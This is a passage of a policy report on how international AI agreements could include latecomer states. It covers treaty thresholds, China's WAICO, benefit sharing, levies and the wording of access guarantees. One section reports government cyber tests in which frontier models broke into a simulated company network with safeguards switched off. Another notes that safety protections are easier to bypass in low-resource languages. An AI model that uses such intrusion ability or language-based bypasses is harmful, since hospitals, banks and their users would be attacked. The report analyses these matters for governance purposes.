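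The number of states whose participation matters would grow each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, and later estimates of the rate are higher. After four years at a threefold rate, training would need 81 times less computation, so work that now takes sixteen chips two years would take them about nine days. The draft would therefore also ban the research that produces these efficiency gains. An agreement without such a ban would have to recalculate V every few years, because a state worth 0.1 today could become a plausible place to build a dangerous model.

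Other proposals set different thresholds, which also changes whose signature matters. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in proposals published since 2023, a 10,000-fold range. A handful of states have companies with enough chips to cross the highest threshold, while almost any state with a research university has enough to cross the lowest.

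One proposal they review, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023), relies on trade. An international body would certify states, not companies or models, for how well they oversee AI. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold chips from those states. Certifying states avoids a technical problem. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, tests cannot yet confidently establish that a particular model is safe.

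This rule could hurt even a latecomer with no AI developers. A clothing factory in Bangladesh that planned its production with a model from an uncertified state could lose its European customers, and it would have trouble proving which model it had used. Members of the ozone treaty decided in 1993 that a comparable ban, on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, was not feasible. A narrower rule covering AI services and chips would be easier to enforce and would fall mainly on the states whose behaviour the certifiers want to change.

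*Sharing the AI Windfall* relies more on incentives. Washington might give allies monitored access to unreleased models if they stopped weaponised AI from spreading within their borders. The essay draws on Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which members of a US-led coalition would share benefits to offset the burden of regulation.

The essay separates benefit sharing, which roughly preserves the balance of power, from power sharing, which changes it. A government asked to abandon its own advanced AI programme may want power sharing. If China stopped and the United States later broke its word, China would have no programme and nothing to bargain with. The distinction also matters for the strongest latecomers, since India might reasonably refuse to trade its freedom to develop AI for access that Washington could cut off. The essay supports sharing with poorer countries on moral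 grounds but sets that case aside, so its strategy offers little to a state with nothing to trade.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to steer AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China now counts 38 members.

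SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written by a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 countries. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Ethiopia and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria or the United Arab Emirates. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 contain nearly half the world's people. Their national populations add up to about two fifths, and China accounts for more than 40% of that total.

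The agreement covers only civilian AI. Members will cooperate on training, coordinate their strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and run a platform matching states that need AI with states that supply it (Magliveras 2026). A Council of all members decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Magliveras, a law professor at the University of the Aegean, thinks the Council could adopt binding rules without a new treaty, but it has adopted none so far.

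A quorum is two thirds of the members, or 20 of the original 29. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could then carry a decision, but two thirds of 20 is just over 13, so it would take 14. He also points out that the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so a very small group could begin taking decisions for the organisation. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, and the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so.

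Members commit to very little. They pay an annual contribution, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union and adjusted for what they can afford, and they must give at least a year's notice before leaving. The agreement does not oblige China to supply models, chips or money, and it does not limit what any member may train.

The most concrete offer came from Xi Jinping, who promised in a speech to provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If these were split evenly among the other WAICO members, each would get about 27 a year. That would be useful to a small ministry, but it is a modest reason to refuse another agreement.

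WAICO also gives its members a chance to be heard by a frontier state, which some of them may value more than the training. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Any state can join WAICO, and members can still sign other agreements. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan are members and also signed Finland's appeal for control of frontier models. Under the calculation, WAICO therefore adds almost nothing to the outside option of a state that can belong to both WAICO and the frontier AI agreement.

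### Trusted partners and the pressure to choose

At their June 2026 summit in France, the G7 governments discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). Such access could help governments find security holes in their own networks before attackers do, since developers sometimes withhold the models that are best at this.

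The offer of trusted-partner access is likely to matter most to governments already close to Washington. Japan could expect to qualify, and it would then want at least as much from a wider agreement. Sierra Leone could not count on an early place on the list, so the offer adds little to its outside option. Even a state that qualified would depend on American goodwill, since the United States or the developer could withdraw access at any time.

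Washington has also considered making states choose between AI groupings. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, an American initiative. The draft warned them against "duplicative initiatives" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It did not name China or WAICO, and the State Department had not sent it as of mid-August. The letter was meant to protect Pax Silica, a US-led grouping that grew from seven states in December 2025 to 25 by August. Some of its members also belong to WAICO.

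Demanding exclusivity would triple what Washington has to offer the state with data centres in the example. The rival offer of 4 counted because the state had to give it up, and if it could keep that offer, it would sign for 2 instead of 6. Forcing a choice would also give WAICO a value that its founding text does not. There is a serious security argument for exclusivity, because a government that gets advanced chips or model weights from the United States and also works closely with Chinese companies may let them leak, deliberately or not. But specific security conditions on chips and weights would deal with the leaks and require a smaller offer.

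### Open-weight models as an alternative to a treaty

Latecomer states can already get capable models without signing an agreement. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in six months, according to Hugging Face figures cited by ChinaTechNews. Google's Gemma had 418 million in 2026, and Meta's Llama had 227 million. Many downloads are automated, so these numbers don't show how many people use each model. Developers have also built more than 300,000 models from Qwen, which is better evidence that people find it useful. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, China presented its low-cost open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, according to The Next Web.

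For a latecomer government, the great advantage of published weights over trusted-partner access is that nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Published weights also come without inspections or reporting duties. But the government still needs chips or a cloud account to run them and staff to adapt them. It also has no claim on the next version, which the company is free not to publish.

If an agreement restricts the publication of dangerous models, its effect on a latecomer such as Bangladesh depends on whether China signs. If China signs and its companies stop publishing such models, Bangladesh loses access to future ones whether or not it signs. That gives Bangladesh a reason to oppose the agreement or ask for compensation, but no reason to stay out once the agreement exists. If China stays out, its companies keep publishing, and only members that forbid the use of those models lose them.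 The restriction then gives Bangladesh a reason to stay out.

A drafter can limit that burden by restricting only models that cross an agreed danger threshold, which would keep most of what a school or clinic needs available. Beyond free models, a treaty can mainly offer compute, trained staff, and help with testing, which are the things open weights do least to provide.

### How far Washington and Beijing can act alone

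The United States can attach conditions to chip exports without a treaty, though it needs Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese cooperation to keep substitutes off the market. China can supply models and data centres to states that dislike those conditions. Neither country can control the other's developers by acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

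On these estimates, any limits on training would lose nearly all their value if either frontier state refused to sign, and latecomers could not pay either one enough to join. Each would sign in exchange for the other's restraint. The latecomers become important later, when the two want the limits to last longer than a couple of years.

Neither government has shown that it wants such limits. In Geneva the United States, which opposes global governance of AI, argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. Beijing speaks much more warmly of international rules, but the organisation it founded sets no rules for frontier models, so Beijing has not yet had to give anything up. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

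Latecomer states could adopt some parts of an agreement without either government. They could share incident reports and test results. They could also jointly deny market access to developers that ignore the rules, which would give India, Brazil and the EU more influence than their compute suggests. But a training cap would achieve nothing if it covered only states that cannot reach it.

A cap should take effect only once the United States and China have both ratified it. However, each state named in such a condition can hold up all the others, and a longer list lets more states do so. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China, Egypt and Iran. A drafter could name only the two frontier states and attach the condition only to the cap, so that incident reporting, testing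 and help for poorer members could begin without them.

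## Choosing what to share and how to pay for it

If help for poorer members can start before any cap on training, the drafter has to decide what form it takes. Dennis and colleagues divide the options by stage of production. A state can receive resources that go into AI, such as chips, data and trained people, access to finished systems, or part of the financial proceeds. They expect a good scheme to combine several options, because each reaches different people. For example, cash can go straight to poor households, while chips go first to the few people in a country who develop AI.

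Frontier states will also ask what happens if a shared model or chip ends up with someone dangerous. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford, combines redistributing economic gains and transferring technology with non-proliferation, which means stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Including safeguards in the original promise to share would also spare latecomers the kind of conditions that nuclear suppliers imposed late.

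Whether a frontier state can take back what it shares also matters a great deal. That power reassures the frontier state but worries states that have come to rely on what they received.

| What a state receives | Who has to act | Can the giver take it back? | Demand it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on a provider's servers | The developer, and whoever pays the bill | Yes, at once | Use of models |
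| Computing time in the cloud | A cloud company, and whoever pays the bill | Yes, at once | Compute |
| Chips | The chipmaker, and the US government where it requires a licence | No, but it can refuse replacements | Compute; freedom to develop AI later |
| Model weights and know-how | The developer | No | Technology; freedom to develop AI later |
| Skills and data | Universities, companies and governments | No | Technology; an informed say in the rules |
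| Money | Governments and developers | Only future payments | Money |

### Use of models through a provider's servers

Most people already use frontier AI by sending questions over the internet to a model that the developer keeps on its own machines. A health ministry can build the same service into its own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. To share access, the developer can charge poorer countries less, or a donor can pay the bill.

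Narrow uses of AI cost little. If 50,000 health workers each asked ten questions a day on 250 working days a year, they would ask 125 million questions. At one cent an answer, that would cost $1.25 million a year, a quarter of the cost of buying each worker a $100 phone.

The phones and connections are the harder part. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study of the region found that 47% of city dwellers had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Free accounts would therefore go mostly to people in cities, who are usually better off.

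Server access carries the lowest security risk of all the ways to share AI itself, because the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Criminals can still use stolen accounts, and a ministry that sends patient records abroad puts patients' privacy at risk.

Latecomers object to the control that makes this option safe. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could threaten to cut off access to force a policy change. A government can limit the damage by using two suppliers from different countries and keeping an open-weight model on local machines as a fallback. The fallback would be less capable, but the clinics could keep working.

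### A joint buyer for poorer states

A small state has little influence over a developer's terms, so several could buy together. Gavi, the alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, is a precedent. UNICEF places the orders, and in 2016 it halved the price it paid for a common childhood vaccine to 84 cents a dose. Speakers at a session on a global compute alliance drew lessons from Gavi, including the need for lasting finance and shared governance with recipients, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*.

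Chia and Ohlenburg (2026), in *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, estimate that governments in low- and middle-income countries spend 13% of GDP, or about $5.4 trillion a year, on public procurement. AI is a small part of this, though Chia and Ohlenburg expect it to grow. If it reached 0.5% of procurement, these governments would spend $27 billion a year on AI. Both totals include China, which accounts for nearly half of these countries' combined output and would buy from its own developers.

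A joint buyer would probably save less on AI than on vaccines. Several manufacturers competed for Gavi's orders, but only a handful of companies sell frontier models, and they have already been cutting prices. Better contract terms may be worth more than lower prices. A buyer acting for forty states could insist on the emergency cut-off that Mia Mottley wants for Barbados, and on testing the models in local languages before paying.

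The buyer risks tying all its members to one supplier. It can avoid this by negotiating standard contracts with several developers and letting each government choose among them.

### Compute and the Bridgetown pools

Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. According to Xinhua, they wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to pay for them jointly, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. Rich countries already do something similar for their own researchers. The EU funds shared supercomputers through its EuroHPC programme, and the United States and Britain have public computing schemes for academics.

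A pool of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, not including the building, network and staff. Running and cooling the chips would take roughly 1.4 megawatts, or $1.8 million of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If users kept the chips busy 70% of the time, renting the same number of chip-hours in the cloud at $2.50 each would cost about $15 million a year, so a purchase would pay for itself in two to three years. At 20% use, it would take most of a decade, and the chips would be out of date long before then.

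The main objection to the pools is that a region with few AI engineers or an unreliable power supply may leave the machines idle. The obvious solution is to rent computing time first and build only where demand appears. Dennis and colleagues also favour the cloud for its flexibility, since skilled developers can rent bare machines and others can rent a service with the tools already installed. But a cloud company can end a rental at any time, a risk that a region avoids by owning its chips.

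Even a modest pool of 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about twelve days, and Scher and colleagues would ban training above that level. An agreement with a limit that low would fund machines that could be used to break it. This security risk is manageable, because the operator can record every job and cap each user's time, and inspectors would find one building easier to check than the same chips spread over fifty universities.

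Washington would have to license the chips for many regions, and it has incentives not to. Dennis and colleagues note that simply buying chips for other states often conflicts with frontier states' wish to control the chips. Neighbouring states would also depend on the host government, which would gain the jobs and could cut them off, so they should agree on its duties before construction begins.

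### Weights, know-how and joint laboratories

Receiving a model's weights gives a state the same lasting control as downloading an open-weight model. Copying the weights costs the developer almost nothing, but the developer loses sales and can no longer stop misuse. It also has to trust the recipient's computer security, because a theft of the weights can't be undone.

Non-proliferation therefore matters most here, and it limits what states can reasonably ask for. It would be better to share only models that independent testers place below the agreed danger threshold than to rely on a delay of a year or two alone, since a model that could plan a cyberattack last year can probably still plan one. The same threshold could govern open-weight publication.

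Know-how includes the algorithms and training methods that developers now mostly keep secret. Sharing it would do more than sharing a finished model to help India stay free to build AI later. But better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which would weaken any limit based on compute. Companies would also resist being made to share, as seabed miners did when a treaty required them to equip a competitor. A fund could instead buy licences from willing developers, as the ozone fund did for factories.

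A joint laboratory would let latecomers take part in the research itself. Dennis and colleagues cite CERN, the European particle physics centre, as a model for sharing costly equipment. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced systems and distribute them to societies that lack them.

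A frontier laboratory would be hard to sustain. Physicists can use an accelerator for decades, but a frontier model falls behind within a year or two. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and both models are now old. Each new generation would cost members more, and the poorest could contribute almost nothing.

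A smaller laboratory has better prospects. SESAME, a research centre in Jordan, lets scientists from countries including Iran, Israel and Pakistan share a powerful X-ray source, and it started with a machine that Germany no longer needed. A similar laboratory in West Africa or the Caribbean could test foreign models and adapt open ones to local languages. This would cost far less than frontier training and carry much less risk, because learning to test a model teaches little about building a dangerous one.

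### Skills and data

Latecomer states need trained people for every other option, whether to run a GPU pool, negotiate a contract or read a safety report. Training poses little security risk, but trainees may leave. In 2022, according to Dennis and colleagues, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. If a course costs $20,000 and a fifth of the graduates stay, the country pays $100,000 for each specialist it keeps. If half stayed, it would pay $40,000. A fund may therefore do better to pay for research posts and jobs at home than for more training places.

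Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 countries that have nominated institutions to a UN-backed network on AI capacity-building, including Kenya, Rwanda, Brazil and China. Companies have an interest in training people to use their products. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned an innovation laboratory in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya.

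Data may be the best investment, because many projects can reuse it. The simplest form is a set of texts or recordings that lets developers adapt a model to a language. Another is a set of test questions, written with native speakers, that shows a government where a model fails. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little written text online, so a test set helps with safety as well as quality. The testers should keep the questions private, because if a developer trains on them, high scores will no longer show how well the model handles the language.

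Foreign developers might take the data and keep the profits. As a possible answer, Dennis and colleagues describe a public data trust that would license data to developers and receive a percentage of the revenue from the resulting models. The trust would have the most bargaining power over material nobody has collected yet, such as recordings of everyday speech in a Caribbean creole.

### Whether latecomer states need frontier models

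The UN's scientific panel on AI published its findings on capacity on 22 November 2026, the day before the Bridgetown summit. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that a country can gain capacity by using existing systems, running or adapting open models, or building narrower systems for particular tasks. The panel found that developers can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. It considers data the most reusable investment and the most neglected. According to UNIN, task-specific applications already have documented benefits in health and agriculture.

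Grigorian (2026) reaches a similar view in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, he points out, which leaves little room for costly programmes to build an AI industry. Governments can still improve conditions for businesses that want to use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends affordable "small AI", meaning systems for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs.

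These arguments are strong for most latecomer states, which would get little from $31 million of chips without reliable electricity. The argument for adoption is also convenient for frontier states, since they would have to share less. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner's complaint about becoming "mere users" applies to any plan that leaves latecomers with subscriptions. The panel answers that adapting a model also builds expertise and independence, which is true as long as somebody keeps publishing good open models.

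There are exceptions. A central bank defending its own network may need a model as good as the attacker's, and a government testing frontier systems needs access to them. Both uses involve a small number of vetted people, so an agreement could provide frontier access for these uses without giving it to everyone.

Adoption may also be too modest a goal if AI eventually does most physical work. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) argues that owners of robots would then get rich, so poor countries should help their own firms acquire AI-enhanced machines. He expects these countries to find exporting harder and to get a relatively small boost from the first wave of AI, which does office work. He assumes AI of this kind without predicting when it will arrive. Spending on power and skills would be useful in that scenario too, but a drafter should not treat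 cheap software as a permanent settlement of the latecomers' claims.

### The UN fund for AI capacity

At the General Assembly's request, UN Secretary-General António Guterres submitted a report in July 2025 on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the aim is to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". The options include AI bonds, debt forgiveness, co-financing from development banks and a voluntary contribution of 0.01% to 0.05% on technology transactions. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres promised to consult governments and possible funders about a Global Fund, and mentioned computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships.

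At the AI summit in India, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he called less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single tech company, according to UN India. That is true only of the very largest companies, those with revenue above $300 billion. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, $3 billion would give each about $23 million, less than the price of the chips for one 1,000-chip pool. The money would go further if countries shared facilities or if the fund concentrated on the poorest.

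The fund was still a proposal when the Bridgetown summit closed, according to allAfrica. Global Issues had reported beforehand that participants were expected to make pledges. If any government has pledged money to the fund, the pledge has not been widely publicized.

The voluntary contribution would probably not fill the gap. To raise $3 billion in a year at 0.05%, it would have to cover $6 trillion of transactions, roughly what the world spends on information technology annually. At 0.01%, it would have to cover $30 trillion. Companies that paid would also bear a cost their competitors could avoid.

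Smaller coalitions have moved faster. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments announced a platform for public-interest AI that would support work on data, compute, talent and finance (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Current AI, a partnership launched at the same summit, started with $400 million in commitments. A small coalition can choose its projects without asking 193 states, but the recipients have less say.

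### Levies on revenue and profit

Some researchers want AI developers to pay more directly. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. A 1% levy on that revenue would have raised $170 million, or $680 million over a year if revenue stayed at that level. Low- and middle-income countries have about 6.8 billion people, so the levy would come to about 10 cents per person a year.

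The money would be more useful spent together than sent out as cash at ten cents each. One company's payments would reach Guterres's $3 billion target in about four and a half years. Alternatively, $680 million would buy the chips for more than twenty pools or pay for 34,000 of the $20,000 training courses. If the cash went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get almost $1.

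Like a seabed royalty, a levy on revenue is fairly easy to check, and it grows with the industry. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so a 1% levy would have raised only $14 million. But a company would owe the levy even if it couldn't afford it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and the levy would have increased that loss by 30%. A developer could also pass the cost to its customers, including clinics in the countries the money is meant to help. Exempting sales in poorer countries would mostly solve that problem.

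A levy on operating profit avoids taxing a company that is losing money, so it would have raised nothing from Anthropic that quarter, whatever the rate. Anthropic had made an operating profit the quarter before and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Developers that compete hard may put their earnings into the next model for years, leaving little profit to tax. Seabed negotiators already worried about this weakness of profit sharing, and the sums are larger here.

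Profit shares make more sense as insurance against extreme success. The Windfall Clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, would have companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Their illustrative schedule exempted profits below 0.1% of world output (now about $120 billion a year). Signing costs a company little today, and the payments could be enormous if AI makes one company far richer than any before it. But the payments are too uncertain for an education ministry to plan a budget around.

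Either levy needs a government to collect it. No UN body can tax a company, so the United States would have to tax its own developers and pass the money on. It has resisted foreign taxes on its technology companies, threatening tariffs after France introduced a 3% tax on large digital companies' French revenue in 2019. Latecomer states can tax AI sales in their own territory, but AI sales in a poor country are small, and its own users would probably bear much of the cost.

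### Equity stakes and government contributions

A developer could instead give shares to an international fund. A 1% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $10 billion. If the fund sold 3% of its holding each year, it would have $300 million to spend. The company would pay no cash, since existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller share of the business. The fund would also gain if AI became far more profitable, and it would not have to define profit or audit the developer's costs.

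The shares' value could fall as quickly as it rose, so the fund would have to base its spending on an average over several years. Shares also create a conflict of interest. If governments depended on the fund's income, they might oppose a strict training cap that protected their citizens but lowered the developers' value, because they would lose money. Non-voting shares would not remove this incentive. The fund could reduce it by gradually selling the AI shares and buying a broad range of other investments.

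Proenca criticises the related idea that poor countries should buy shares in frontier AI companies through sovereign wealth funds. He would rather they helped local firms accumulate productive machines. Donated shares mostly avoid this objection because the country gives up no capital, and the income from the shares could pay for those machines. Developers would still need a reason to donate the shares.

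Government contributions need no new tax, and the ozone fund has run on them since 1991. If states raised $3 billion over three years on the UN scale, the United States would owe about $220 million a year and China about $200 million. Both could easily afford this, but the United States rejects global governance of AI, and the wider UN is short of money. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) reports that Guterres warned in January of "imminent financial collapse" because of record unpaid contributions. It also describes a sharp fall in development aid, so a contribution to an AI fund might replace other aid, such as money for clinics.

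The best source therefore depends on what the payment is for. Skills, data and local testing are cheap enough for willing governments and foundations to start funding now. A revenue levy is better suited to compensating states that accept a training cap, and it could last as long as the cap. The United States would have to agree to both the levy and the cap, and developers would have a weaker case against the levy if the cap protected them from new rivals.

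## Writing an access guarantee that keeps its value

Latecomer states receive most forms of sharing through an access guarantee, whether for cheaper subscriptions or time on a regional GPU pool. The wording has to remain effective through several generations of AI, because some states will need years to make full use of the guarantee. In a treaty of this kind, a supplier state is a member whose developers or cloud companies provide the access, and a holder is a state entitled to it.

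### What starts the duty

A drafter could write that "a supplier state shall provide access when a holder requests it". Under this wording, holders can wait until they have staff and connections, and nobody pays for idle accounts. But a small ministry may never send the request, and a reluctant supplier can keep asking for more information. If few holders have applied by the second year, or applications stay open for more than three months, the guarantee is already failing.

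A fixed start date, such as "from 1 January 2029", needs no application and leaves little to argue about. The risk is waste, which would show up as accounts that hardly anybody has used by the end of the first year.

Suppliers would probably prefer a duty that depends on success, for example "once a developer's annual profit exceeds $50 billion", because they would then share only gains that exist. However, the developer partly controls whether it reaches that threshold, as it would partly control the profit subject to a levy. Seabed revenue depends on commercial mining starting, and its beneficiaries are still waiting. If members spend their first meetings arguing over the definition of profit, latecomers should expect a similar wait.

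A fixed start date works best for a basic service, while access to anything beyond it should begin with a request. The treaty should treat a request as complete after 30 days unless the supplier lists what is missing. An event-based trigger makes sense for compensation tied to a training cap, because the payment should start when the cap's burden does.

### What the supplier owes as models improve

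The price of a given level of AI performance falls so fast that a promise to provide that level soon costs almost nothing to keep. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of maths, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

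Suppose a treaty promises a health ministry the 125 million answers a year costed earlier. When the treaty is signed, the best public model provides them for $1.25 million, or one cent each. The table shows the ministry's position two years later under four definitions of the promise. It assumes that the newest model still costs one cent an answer and that the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates it did in one year.

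| Promise | What the ministry gets after two years | Yearly cost to the supplier by then |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the best model at signature | 125 million answers from a system two years behind | $7,400 |
| The newest public model | 125 million answers from the current best | $1.25 million |
| Performance of the best model twelve months earlier | 125 million answers from a system one year behind | $96,000 |
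| A fixed share of compute | 6.8 times the original processing power, for any model it can obtain | The same share of a larger bill |

Signing-date performance is easy to verify because testers can keep using the same questions. But the supplier would be complying in full while spending 1/169 of the original amount. The fall could be steeper. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly achieved score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slowed steadily in between, the supplier would be spending about 1/350 of the original amount. The 1988 satellite plan has a similar defect because it still assumes dishes up to 5.5 metres across. A holder will notice the problem when its own staff start paying for other subscriptions.

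The treaty should not specify a rate of price decline, because the estimates vary too much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test and 3.23-fold a year on another. At the lower rate, the ministry's service would still cost about $120,000 after two years.

A guarantee of "the newest public model" stays current without a formula, so it commits the supplier to more than a guarantee of signing-date performance does. Its weak point is the word "public", because a developer can sell its best system to selected customers and offer everyone else a restricted version, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The warning sign is a widening gap between what selected and ordinary customers can buy.

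A fixed lag costs the supplier less and gives it a commercial lead, but a twelve-month lag may offer a state nothing it couldn't download for free. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. AISI cautions that open models may not make the same recent jumps in cyber ability, so the gap could widen again. A drafter who uses a lag should also require that the guaranteed service never score below the best open-weight model, which holders can check with their own tests.

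A fixed share of compute grows with the industry and lets the holder choose what to run, but it is hard to measure. Epoch AI found that while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips suit that work better. If a supplier met a 1% promise with chips of the old kind, the holder's share of agent capacity would fall to about 0.3% in two years. The holder faces this risk when its chips are a generation older than the supplier's.

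For most latecomer states, the best guarantee is probably access to the newest public model, with performance at least as good as that of open-weight models. The amount of access also needs careful definition, because an agent that works all day uses far more compute than a single answer. Members could define it as a basket of public tasks, such as advising a nurse or checking a network for known flaws, and update the basket every year, as statisticians do for consumer prices.

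### What silence means

Suppliers will want to retire old models and change their terms without waiting for replies from 150 ministries. They could do so under a rule that treats a holder's failure to object within 90 days as consent, but the same rule eroded reserved satellite slots. Members should be suspicious if the same few governments send all the objections.

The opposite rule, "no reduction takes effect without the holder's written agreement", protects the states least able to reply. It could also force a developer to keep an obsolete model running because one ministry has stopped answering letters. The rule is too strict if suppliers are paying to maintain services that nobody uses.

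A third wording gives the decision to a body with the time to make it: "if a holder does not reply within 60 days, the secretariat shall decide on its behalf". The secretariat would need engineers and independence from the suppliers, and holders should watch for one that approves every change. This is still the best of the three wordings for reductions in access. Improvements can go ahead without a reply. If a supplier ignores a holder's request for 60 days, the request should succeed.

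### Whether a holder may lease or sell its access

Supplier states will prefer the clause "access is not transferable", because they want to know who is using the system. But under that clause, a state that can use only a fifth of a $1.25 million service would get nothing for the other $1 million. Large unused balances in the poorest countries would show that the ban on transfers is too costly.

If holders may "transfer access freely", they can make money from it, as Tonga did by leasing out satellite positions. The buyers would mostly be foreign companies that know its value better than the sellers do. Someone barred from using a model could also buy access through a small state. Signs of these problems would be intermediaries applying on behalf of ministries and sales at a small fraction of the market price.

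A compromise would let holders "pool access, or lend it to one another for up to a year", and have the secretariat buy back what they don't use at a published price. If that price were half the access's value, a state with $1 million unused would get $500,000. A large neighbour might still use most of a regional pool, and repeated borrowing by the same state every year would show this.

### Why suppliers will withhold some functions

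The hardest conflict is between guaranteed access and the wish to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Recent tests of hacking ability help explain the suppliers' fear. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many good security practices and, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), contains no deliberately planted way in.

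*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an earlier 32-step AISI test, did so in only three of ten attempts.

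These conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, a supplier state that guaranteed unrestricted access to such a model could give criminals a cheap way to break into hospitals and banks, including the holders' own.

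AISI's figures on open-weight models suggest that withholding an ability usually delays its spread by months rather than years. That delay is valuable to defenders who use it to repair their systems, but much less so to a latecomer state whose defenders can't use the model either, because attackers may eventually get an equivalent while the state's networks remain unrepaired.

### The cut-off of June 2026

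Latecomers also have a recent reason to fear being cut off arbitrarily. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

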